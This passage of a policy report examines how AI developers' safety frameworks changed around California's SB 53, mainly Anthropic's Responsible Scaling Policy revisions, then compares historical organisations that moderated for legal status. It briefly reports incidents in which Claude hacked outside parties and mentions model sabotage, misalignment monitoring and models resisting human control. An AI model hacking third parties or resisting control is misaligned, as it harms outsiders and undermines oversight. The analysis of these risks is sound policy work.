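| Models used inside the company | No binding provisions, according to one critic | Public reports on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than released ones |

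Anthropic's enforceable compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped cyberattacks, which earlier versions had mentioned but not made a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale that concerns it most. Anthropic could not easily have dropped them from its compliance framework, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks.

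The compliance framework's commitments look less firm than those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes his criticism and a long reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches the risks of internal use, so a description with few firm promises could satisfy the law.

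According to thezvi's summary of the reply, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. A company could want flexibility because it fears fines for breaking precise promises or because it expects to learn that some of its promises were mistaken, and his answer fits either explanation.

An earlier section suggested testing for this by checking whether developers move numbers, deadlines and named tests into documents that no law covers. Anthropic had nothing to move in this way, because it had no enforceable framework before December 2025. It wrote a new document for the law and kept its broader plans, and later its dated goals, in voluntary ones. The result is similar in one important way, since the state can punish a breach of the new document but probably not of the others. But the separation may also have protected the voluntary policy, because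 Anthropic's lawyers would have had a reason to question every ambitious sentence in a document that served both purposes.

### What version 3.0 removed

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and fifth largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such capable models would require.

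In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise that Anthropic would stop if necessary, whatever its competitors did.

The original version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this exception much broader by letting Anthropic reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

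Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the default, as Williams and Freund explain. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. Under the new one, it starts with roughly its current safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, because it now keeps the weaker safeguards in that case instead of the strict ones. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

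Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but it has not yet matched their safeguards.

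Williams and Freund identify several other changes.

| Part of the policy | What happened in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate | Removed, except in the two situations above |
| Protecting model weights from hackers working for states | Became a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future capabilities | Specified one level ahead instead of two |
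| Radiological and nuclear risks | Removed |
| Existing safeguards against misuse and theft | Kept |
| Officer in charge of the policy, anonymous reporting by staff, yearly outside review of procedures | Kept |
| Risk Reports every three to six months | Added |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals | Added |
| Effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar | Added |

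Anthropic also removed a threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, a model that could do all of an entry-level Anthropic researcher's work would have required an "affirmative case", a document explaining how the company had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. The new threshold, which defines a highly capable model, is much higher. Reaching it leads to safety projects and more reporting, while Anthropic now presents making a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely as a recommendation to the industry.

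On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old threshold but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for such models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. This suggests a simpler explanation than SB 53 for the timing, because a commitment becomes much more burdensome when a company will soon have to act on it.

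The law may have contributed to some of the additions. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain much the same information as the quarterly reports required by SB 53 and the safety reports expected under the EU's code of practice. SB 53 keeps the quarterly summaries confidential, but Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions. In March 2026, it also published a wider policy on how employees can report breaches and how it protects them from retaliation, which SB 53 also covers. If legal duties made these documents easier to produce, the law may have strengthened part of the voluntary policy.

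Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They argued that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of very capable models.

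### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) said it revised its safety framework because tests were unclear, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly achieve future safeguards alone.

The tests have not settled, for example, how much Anthropic's models raise the risk of biological weapons. The models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but that is difficult when it cannot tell whether it has crossed one.

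The unclear tests could also distort Anthropic's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, felt this pressure strongly, although he did not think the company had reached unreasonable conclusions. A fine could have a similar effect by discouraging managers from recording an alarming result. But Anthropic had imposed these requirements on itself, and a long pause would have cost far more than any fine under SB 53.

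Karnofsky also argues that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because teams across the company knew they had to meet that goal. The policy's fourth and fifth levels had no such effect. Anthropic would have needed to protect its weights from the world's best-equipped hackers, and he saw no plausible way to do this within a couple of years without a pause or a comparable slowdown. A report by RAND, a research institute, described the strictest of these security standards as "currently not possible".

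Anthropic's main justification was competition. It argued that if it paused to add safeguards while other developers continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the two-developer example in an earlier section, although Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity and would not stop even if Anthropic offered to do the same.

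Karnofsky does not list fear of legal penalties among his reasons for the change. He began pushing for it in February 2025, about seven months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic's announcement mentions SB 53 only as a successful example of governments adopting ideas from voluntary frameworks. The company complained that governments had done too little, which would make version 3.0 evidence for the argument that promises weaken without a law.

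Anthropic has reasons to describe its motives favourably, and companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, so a legal explanation remains plausible even though no public statement by the company supports it. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them. Karnofsky does not expect any frontier developer to pause unilaterally for long because of a safety policy. If Anthropic's leaders agreed with him, leaving an apparent promise to pause in the company's policy would have become riskier in January 2026, when the law took effect. If this explanation is right, the law led Anthropic to drop the promise by discouraging it from making promises it did not expect to keep.

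Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, the company should campaign hard for strict rules. At the time, they thought its efforts fell short.

### Weaker promises before the law

Anthropic had been loosening its policy long before SB 53. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier revisions, the largest of which was version 2.0 in October 2024.

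Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy removed some of the precise numbers that critics would expect a legal department to remove. The original policy had required Anthropic to use 1% of a model's computing power when trying to bring out its dangerous abilities, and to leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached a threshold. Version 2.0 replaced these numbers with general requirements. It also made the required safeguards less specific and extended the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six.

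Anthropic explained that specific methods quickly went out of date and that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. It also admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of its policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and run evaluations in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these failures created minimal risk at most.

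Under SB 53, California could have sought up to $4 million for such lapses if the same promises had appeared in a compliance framework and each failure had counted as one violation. Even without a penalty, the lapses could have been embarrassing. A company with this experience would have good reason to keep exact numbers of days and computing margins out of an enforceable document. But Anthropic removed the numbers in October 2024, before any such law existed, because it had found them hard to follow and thought some of them unhelpful.

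Version 2.0 was stricter in other ways. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and introduced reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. In March 2025 it added another threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

A smaller revision in May 2025 weakened a security promise. Anthropic's third safety level had been meant to stop all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question. The company first activated the third level that month, so this promise also became narrower just as Anthropic had to meet it.

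The prospect of a law could still have influenced these revisions. California's legislature debated SB 1047 during 2024, and the EU adopted its AI Act the same year. But the revisions followed Anthropic's own difficulties with the policy more closely than they followed any legal deadline.

### Four revisions after version 3.0

If the new laws were steadily weakening Anthropic's promises, the revisions after February 2026 should mostly have gone in one direction. They did not.

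| Version | Stronger or clearer | Weaker or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the policy does not cover | No major change |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | No major change |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | The threshold for new weapons covers disasters comparable to COVID-19, where it had covered only far worse ones | A model must be able to replace scarce experts, where before it only had to help significantly |
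| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction in a public Risk Report | Only 200 employees must receive the completely unredacted report, where previously all staff with regular clearance did |

Some of the wording became more specific. In version 3.3, Anthropic gave an example of a well-resourced team (one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes) and said that the experts it meant number in the hundreds worldwide. The threshold for automated research also became more precise. A model now crosses it if the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

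The policy includes an example of doubled progress. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their methods three times as efficient, scale increases ninefold. At double speed, a year would contain two normal years of progress, increasing scale 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough if it produced less than double the progress.

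The more precise wording made the threshold harder to reach in one respect. Anthropic explained in July that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because it wanted the threshold to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement. Since one revision can make a promise both clearer and narrower, counting vague words would be a poor way to measure whether a framework had become weaker.

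### What Anthropic did in practice

Anthropic weakened its written safety commitments in February 2026, but its safety work did not obviously weaken as well. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that month but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited group of partners for cyber defence. He estimated that the company probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Amodei has an interest in presenting the decision favourably, but the delay itself was public.

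The new voluntary goals also had some effect. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself and had said it was moderately confident of reaching the goal. So the example shows that a non-binding goal can lead a company to do the work, but not that it can make a company do something it would rather avoid.

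Anthropic also continued to publish risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misaligned models for more than 60 pages, with sections on internal monitoring, the review of models before internal use and the limits of the analysis. A public report of this length goes well beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires when a developer releases a model.

The clearest evidence came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according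 to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to develop later models.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months after removing its promise to pause, the company was voluntarily pausing some of its work.

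No state law required any of this, and it was probably expensive. If a three-month delay costs a developer $500 million, as in an earlier example, a six-week delay would cost about $250 million, or 250 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. A company that aimed only to meet the legal minimum would have had little reason to accept that cost.

Anthropic's actions may still have had a legal or political purpose. The announcement came two weeks after California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay containing the announcement, proposed principles for new legislation and presented the company's actions as first steps towards following them. This resembles the economic model in which a leading company acts before the regulator to influence the standard. If that was Anthropic's purpose, the prospect of a stricter law increased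 its safety effort, at least for a while. The company has not yet formalised these steps, though it hopes to do so over time, so for now it can reverse them more easily than it could revise a published policy.

Anthropic's record also contains serious failures. Calvin's list of criticisms includes incidents in which Claude hacked outside parties. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later walked that back. Calvin also objected to the company's large spending on computing power to accelerate AI research. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of these matters better, including the letter. The delays are good evidence that a company can remove a promise and still do what it promised, but they do not show that Anthropic's safety practices were adequate.

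### Other developers

In April 2025, six months after Anthropic had broadened its exception for competitors' behaviour, OpenAI added a similar one to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could now adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. SB 53 was not yet law, so the clause is further evidence that competition can weaken promises before a state makes them enforceable.

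In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group argued that the framework therefore required protections against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those protections for models that could also work independently for long periods.

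The allegation shows how vague wording could help a developer avoid a fine, though it is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. The dispute also gives OpenAI a reason to clarify its framework, which it could do by promising more or by promising less. If developers repeatedly resolved such ambiguities by promising less, that would be much stronger evidence for the critics than Anthropic's version 3.0.

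In September 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law, Google DeepMind expanded its framework. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and gave more attention to models that might resist human control. A company that expected any written promise to become a liability might have waited or left these subjects out.

The EU's voluntary code of practice let developers choose more directly how much to promise under the same law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act, which it still had to follow. Its complaint is unusually direct evidence that legal exposure can make a company unwilling to make a commitment, but the other companies' signatures suggest that this reluctance varies a lot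 between companies.

China's filing system is less useful for this comparison, because its reviews of content reveal little about developers' promises on catastrophic risk.

### Whether the laws caused the changes

The table brings together the main changes. It includes Anthropic's actions in November 2026, although these were not a revision of its framework.

| Developer and date | Legal situation | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
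|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No American law enforced frameworks | Fewer exact numbers, longer gaps between tests, new research threshold | Mostly looser | Rigid methods went out of date |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before SB 53 became law | Clause on competitors' safeguards | Weaker | Competitors might release risky systems |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Before SB 53 became law | More insiders excluded from security standard | Weaker | Small effect on the relevant risks |
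| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SB 53 close to becoming law | Manipulation threshold, more on loss of control | Stronger | Wider range of serious risks |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | SB 53 about to take effect | Separate compliance framework | Mixed | Legal duty |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | SB 53 in force | Pause promise removed, Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Weaker promises, more disclosure | Competitors, unclear tests, unreachable targets |
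| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | SB 53 in force | Four revisions | Mixed | Clearer thresholds, better oversight |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Stricter laws under discussion | Training delayed and releases paused | Stronger practice | Higher standard of safety |

Developers weakened their promises both before and after SB 53 became law, so the law was not necessary for this to happen. Companies facing the same rules also moved in different directions. Google DeepMind expanded its framework just before SB 53 became law, and developers covered by the EU's AI Act made different choices about the code of practice. Before SB 53 became law, Anthropic (in October 2024) and OpenAI (in April 2025) had both allowed themselves weaker safeguards if competitors did less. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework then made its promises depend much more heavily on competitors. Competition explains the similarity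 between Anthropic and OpenAI better than California's penalties do. The two companies could also have influenced each other, since developers read and copy each other's frameworks.

A law could still have made existing pressures worse. Anthropic might have kept more of its old promises, or used a single document, if no Attorney General had been able to enforce them. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because few frontier developers are unregulated. Anthropic also made most of the changes in the table, and unlike its competitors, it endorsed the law and published unusually detailed explanations of its revisions.

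The compliance frameworks will provide better evidence than the voluntary policies of whether regulation weakens safety commitments, because a precise promise in a compliance framework creates a legal risk. If developers respond to lawsuits by deleting thresholds, replacing named tests with general descriptions or narrowing the definition of a breach, the revisions that SB 53 requires them to publish should show it. Researchers would still have to check whether developers had stopped running the tests.

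## Organisations that changed their positions to gain legal status

California can fine an AI developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but it cannot refuse the developer permission to operate. Revisions to these frameworks are therefore weak evidence of what a company would give up to obtain or keep a licence. Political parties, churches, unions and charities have had to decide what to give up for legal status many times. Governments have offered them places on the ballot, relief from prosecution or tax-deductible donations in return for changing what they taught, who held office within them or what they said in public.

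These cases can show whether organisations moderate (move towards positions the authority finds acceptable) and whether their most committed members then leave. Most of the organisations changed what they said, but their conduct often changed later and by less. Some of the people who left were the moderates.

### The Spanish Communist Party

General Francisco Franco banned the Communist Party of Spain after he won the civil war in 1939. He died in November 1975, and Adolfo Suárez, who became prime minister in 1976, planned free elections for June 1977. Suárez could offer the Communists legal status, which would let them put up candidates and organise without fear of arrest. The offer was risky for him because many army officers still saw the party as the enemy they had defeated in the war.

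Spain's penal code outlawed parties that took orders from abroad and wanted a totalitarian state, so the Spanish Communist Party had to present itself as democratic and independent of Moscow. The prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, also needed it to accept King Juan Carlos, whom Franco had chosen as his successor. Suárez met the party's leader, Santiago Carrillo, in secret in February 1977 and legalised the party on 9 April.

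Within a week, the party's central committee accepted the monarchy and the national flag. Its members had fought for a republic, and many had gone to prison or into exile, so this was a large concession. In 1978 the party also dropped Leninism from its official doctrine.

The party then kept its promises. It signed the Moncloa Pacts of October 1977, in which the main parties accepted limits on wage rises, and backed the 1978 constitution, which made Spain a parliamentary monarchy. Its new positions brought it little electoral success. It won about 9% of the vote and 20 of the 350 seats in 1977, and only 4 seats in 1982.

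The prospect of legal status probably explains why the party accepted the king, but not why it had become more moderate overall. In 1956 it had called for reconciliation between the two sides of the civil war, and in 1968 it had condemned the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. It had no realistic hope of becoming legal at either time.

Supporters of Moscow began to leave soon after that condemnation, years before legalisation. More left in the early 1980s, and some of them founded a rival communist party in 1984. Membership fell from roughly 200,000 in 1977 to fewer than 100,000 in 1983. But in 1985 the party also expelled Carrillo, who had negotiated the compromise, and his group later merged into the larger Socialist Party. Since both opponents and supporters of the compromise left, electoral defeat and quarrels over the leadership probably mattered more than accepting the king. The party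 readopted Marxism-Leninism in 2017, when its legal status no longer depended on its doctrine.

### The Latter-day Saints and plural marriage

According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage* (2016), church members regarded plural marriage, in which one man marries several women, as a commandment from God for half a century from the early 1840s. Most of them lived in Utah, a territory under federal control. The federal government wanted plural marriage to end. In return, it could offer to stop prosecuting members and seizing church property, and eventually to admit Utah as a state.

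Congress passed its first law against polygamy in 1862 and later made the penalties much harsher. An 1882 law punished men who lived with more than one wife with six months in prison and a $300 fine. An 1887 law dissolved the Mormon church's corporation and ordered the forfeiture of its property above $50,000. At first, this pressure made members more determined to resist. Between 1885 and 1889, most of the church's senior leaders were in hiding or in prison.

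Pressure on the church to give up plural marriage rose sharply in 1890. In May, the Supreme Court allowed the confiscations to continue, which put the church's temples at risk. The Court also upheld an Idaho law that denied the vote to members who merely believed in plural marriage, and Congress was considering a bill to extend this ban nationwide. According to Lyman's *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, James Blaine, a powerful Republican, got the bill postponed on condition that church leaders changed their position.

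The leaders quietly prohibited most new plural marriages in June. In late September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a public declaration known as the Manifesto. Quinn's *LDS Church Authority and New Plural Marriages, 1890-1904* quotes its advice against any marriage "forbidden by the law of the land". A church-owned newspaper wrote that anyone who found this language indefinite must be "exceedingly dense or determined to find fault". But Woodruff did not mention the laws of other countries or tell men who already had several wives what to do.

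All the senior leaders who had plural wives kept living with them, according to Utah History to Go's *The History of Polygamy*. Church officials also performed new plural marriages, mainly in Mexico and Canada. An incomplete church ledger of marriages outside the temples lists 315 between October 1890 and September 1903. Of these, 25 (7.9%) were plural, and 18 of the 25 took place in Mexico.

The federal government relented long before plural marriage ended. Prosecutions declined, President Benjamin Harrison granted an amnesty in 1893, and Utah became a state in 1896. Congress had required the new state's constitution to ban plural marriage, but the federal laws behind the earlier pressure no longer applied there, and the state enforced its own ban loosely. Driggs's *Twentieth Century Polygamy and Fundamentalist Mormons in Southern Utah* recounts how members gradually began to enter new plural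 marriages again.

The church needed federal recognition again when Utah chose two church leaders for Congress. The House refused to seat B. H. Roberts, who had three wives, after opponents gathered 7 million signatures against him. Senators then spent four years debating whether to let Reed Smoot keep his seat, although he had only one wife. In April 1904, during the hearings on Smoot, the church announced that it would excommunicate anyone who entered a new plural marriage.

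The clearest departures followed that announcement, which came 14 years after the Manifesto. Two apostles, members of the church's second-highest governing body, lost their positions for continuing to perform plural marriages. The church later excommunicated one of them, along with other members who refused to stop. Some of those members formed independent groups, often called fundamentalist Mormons. Believers in plural marriage could stay in the church while its declaration was ambiguous, but many could not once it enforced a clear rule.

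### American unions and the anti-communist affidavits

American unions relied heavily on the National Labor Relations Board, although they did not need a licence. This federal agency holds elections in which workers choose a union and hears complaints against employers. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 denied these services to any union whose officers did not sign an annual affidavit. Each officer had to swear that he did not belong to or support the Communist Party and did not believe in overthrowing the government by force or other illegal means. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1950, although the six justices who took part split evenly over the clause about beliefs.

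Many leaders in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of industrial unions, refused to sign at first, including some who were not Communists. But a union that had not signed could not appear on the ballot in a Board election, so a rival that had signed could win over its members. Most CIO unions had signed by the end of 1949.

The affidavits changed who could hold union office more than they changed officers' beliefs. Some Communists stepped down, and others left the party so they could sign. Maurice Travis, an officer of the Mine, Mill and Smelter Workers, resigned from the party in 1949 and signed, but announced that he still believed in communism. The government later prosecuted him for swearing falsely, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1961.

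The largest departures in this case were expulsions. In 1949 and 1950, the CIO expelled 11 unions with close to a million members in total, accusing them of following the Communist line. The largest, the United Electrical Workers, was expelled even though its officers had signed the affidavits required by the state only weeks earlier. Rival unions then recruited many of the expelled unions' members, and most of the 11 gradually disappeared. The United Electrical Workers survived, with about 25,000 members in 2025.

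The law was only one cause of the split. The CIO's leaders had also quarrelled with the left-wing unions over foreign policy and the 1948 presidential election, in which several of those unions supported Henry Wallace against President Harry Truman. Still, the affidavit requirement had already helped rivals take members from unions that refused to sign, which probably made the left-wing unions easier to expel.

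### Charities and the right to lobby

Charities usually have to give up less for legal status. In the United States, donors to a recognised charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity may not do a "substantial" amount of lobbying. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has refused to define the word. *A Needless Silence* (Berry, 2004) reports on a survey of more than 1,700 charities. The survey comes from a book Berry wrote with David Arons.

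Many charities gave up more than the law required. Almost half of the respondents wrongly believed that their organisation had no right to take a public stand on federal legislation, and 45% wrongly thought it was not allowed to host a debate between election candidates.

Charities could have avoided much of this uncertainty by choosing a numerical limit on lobbying instead of the vague one, as a 1976 law allows. The numerical limit lets a charity spend up to 20% of its revenue on lobbying, depending on its size. The form takes about a minute, but only about 2% of charities had chosen this option. Tax filings from 2003 show that charities dependent on government grants were less likely to choose it than those dependent on public donations. The grant-dependent charities may have been less interested in lobbying or more worried about annoying the government.

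Berry blames an exaggerated fear of audits. The IRS had few people to monitor lobbying, but executives still told the story of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that lost its tax-deductible status in 1966, the day after it ran newspaper advertisements against flooding part of the Grand Canyon. More than 30 years later, they spoke as if this had happened recently, and that one punishment under a vague rule was still making charities cautious.

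Some charities did more political work than they admitted. One director told Berry, "We harass our state legislator all the time", while insisting that her organisation was not involved in public affairs. Her charity concealed political work that was probably legal, unlike the Latter-day Saints, who had announced a larger change than they made.

The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Research shows nonprofits are lobbying less over last 20 years ago* (2023) reports a survey in which fewer than a third of American nonprofits had lobbied or advocated for policies in the previous five years, down from nearly three-quarters in 2000. The share that knew the lobbying rules well also fell, from more than half to less than a third. The basic limits on lobbying did not change over those two decades, so they cannot explain the decline by themselves.

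Canada provides a better test, because scrutiny there increased suddenly. A registered charity could generally spend up to 10% of its resources on political activities, such as urging the public to contact politicians, but could not support a party or candidate. In 2012 the government began funding special audits of charities' political activities. A charity that failed one could lose its charitable status.

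Gareth Kirkby, a graduate student, interviewed the leaders of 16 charities anonymously and found what he called "advocacy chill", according to Global News' *Charities muffled harassed by Canada Revenue Agency audits study*. The Government of Canada's *Report of the Consultation Panel on the Political Activities of Charities* describes many similar complaints made to an expert panel. Interviews and complaints can show that some charities became more cautious, but not how many.

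In *Sector Monitor*, Lasby and Cordeaux provide better evidence on how the extra scrutiny affected charities. They surveyed 1,845 charities in late 2015 and early 2016 for Imagine Canada, which represents the sector. Among charities active in public policy, 78% reported no effect and 21% reported a negative one. The share reporting harm was 46% among the most politically active charities.

Between 2010 and 2015, charities became more worried about breaking the rules but not much less active. Among those involved in public policy, the share that saw this risk as a barrier rose from 56% to 64%. On a comparable basis, the share of charities involved in public policy went from 76% to 77%. The share engaged in political activities in the narrower legal sense fell from 39% to 35%, which Lasby and Cordeaux regard as very little change.

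The audits probably affected many more charities than the tax agency examined. About two-thirds of the charities surveyed were active in public policy, and about 9% of those said the scrutiny had led them to reduce or stop some activities, or to consider doing so. If both shares held for the roughly 35,600 charities the survey was meant to represent, about 2,100 would have given this answer, or about 40 for each of the 54 audits. Fewer than that must have actually cut back, since some had only considered it.

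A count of activities can also miss a change in tone. A charity that stopped criticising ministers and began sending them polite briefing notes would appear equally active in both years. Some charities said they worded public statements more carefully or censored themselves on social media. Canada's revenue minister suspended the remaining audits in May 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Lebouthillier welcomes the Panel Report on the public consultations on charities* (2017).

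This research is useful evidence on whether organisations speak out less when their legal status is threatened, but little of it concerns whether outspoken employees resigned.

### Islamist parties in elections

Several governments in the Middle East have let Islamists, whose political programmes draw on Islamic teaching, compete in elections. *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (Schwedler, 2011) reviews research on how this affected them. According to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, an opposition group usually had to give up violence and revolution, accept the country's basic institutions and seek power through elections before it was allowed to take part.

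Jordan and Yemen both let Islamist parties compete in elections in the 1990s. Jordan's Islamic Action Front became more moderate, by which Schwedler means more open to other points of view, and by the middle of the decade it was routinely cooperating with leftists and liberals. Yemen's Islah party as a whole did not become more moderate, even though it had good reason to look for new partners after 1994, when its alliance with the president's party began to break down.

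Schwedler attributes the difference to the parties' internal politics. The Islamic Action Front debated at length whether Islam permitted it to take part in pluralist politics. It then voted, and the losing side accepted the result. Islah was more divided and never had a comparable debate. Even in Jordan, many Islamists would not negotiate over questions they believed Islamic law had already settled.

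The Jordanian party's conduct broadly matched the positions it had adopted. But as Schwedler points out in *Faith in moderation*, a party might behave moderately while keeping its radical aims. She therefore gives more weight to a party's internal debates than to its speeches or its decision to stand in elections.

In one of the best-known departures in this research, moderate activists who disagreed with the goals and tactics of Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood left in 1996 to found the Wasat (Centre) Party. Some of its leaders had come to favour working with people they had once shunned. The founders had become more moderate, but the Egyptian government had still not granted the party the legal status they wanted when Schwedler was writing.

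### Why organisations moderate

Researchers disagree about whether recognition causes moderation. The "inclusion-moderation hypothesis", which holds that it does, has guided much of the academic work on mainstream Islamists, according to Brookings' *Why we need to rethink political Islam*. The hypothesis is usually that when a government opens elections, a party changes its tactics to benefit from them, and its members' beliefs slowly follow. Carrie Wickham found that leaders of the Wasat Party had adopted some positions for practical reasons and later came to hold them as principles.

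Schwedler is not convinced that this kind of "learning" explains much, since two people can have the same experience and only one may change. Wickham thinks cooperation with rivals made Islamists more moderate, while Schwedler thinks they cooperated because their ideas had already shifted.

Other researchers argue that the moderates were there from the beginning. Michaelle Browers points out that rival groups can start working together only if somebody already wants to cooperate. Güneş Murat Tezcür suggests that elections may make moderates more visible without increasing their number. The Spanish Communists fit this explanation well, because much of their change came before the government had anything to offer them.

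Repression is another possible cause. Turkey's army repeatedly intervened when Islamists gained power, and the country's main Islamist movement became more moderate. But Berna Turam found that many secular Turks also became more accepting of Islamists over the same period, so the movement was not simply giving way to the army. Federal repression clearly mattered to the Latter-day Saints, whose leaders gave in when they were about to lose their temples, but the same pressure had failed for the previous 28 years. In Algeria in the 1990s, one Islamist organisation gave up violence while another became more extreme.

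These explanations are hard to separate, partly because governments often made an offer and a threat at the same time. The evidence on people's beliefs is also skewed, since foreign researchers mostly meet liberal leaders in large cities, who may differ from other members.

The order of events gives some evidence of why an organisation changed. An organisation that changed before it had any prospect of recognition must have had other reasons. If its members returned to their old conduct once the pressure eased, as some Latter-day Saints did after Utah became a state, they had probably not changed their minds. Across these cases, the desire for recognition seems to explain the timing and wording of an organisation's final concession better than any deeper change in its members' beliefs.

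Moderation can also harm people outside the organisation. Tezcür argues that it can strengthen an authoritarian government by removing opponents who would have pushed harder for reform. Similarly, an AI licensing authority could lose some of its best-informed critics if developers became reluctant to disagree with it.

### How far the cases apply to AI developers

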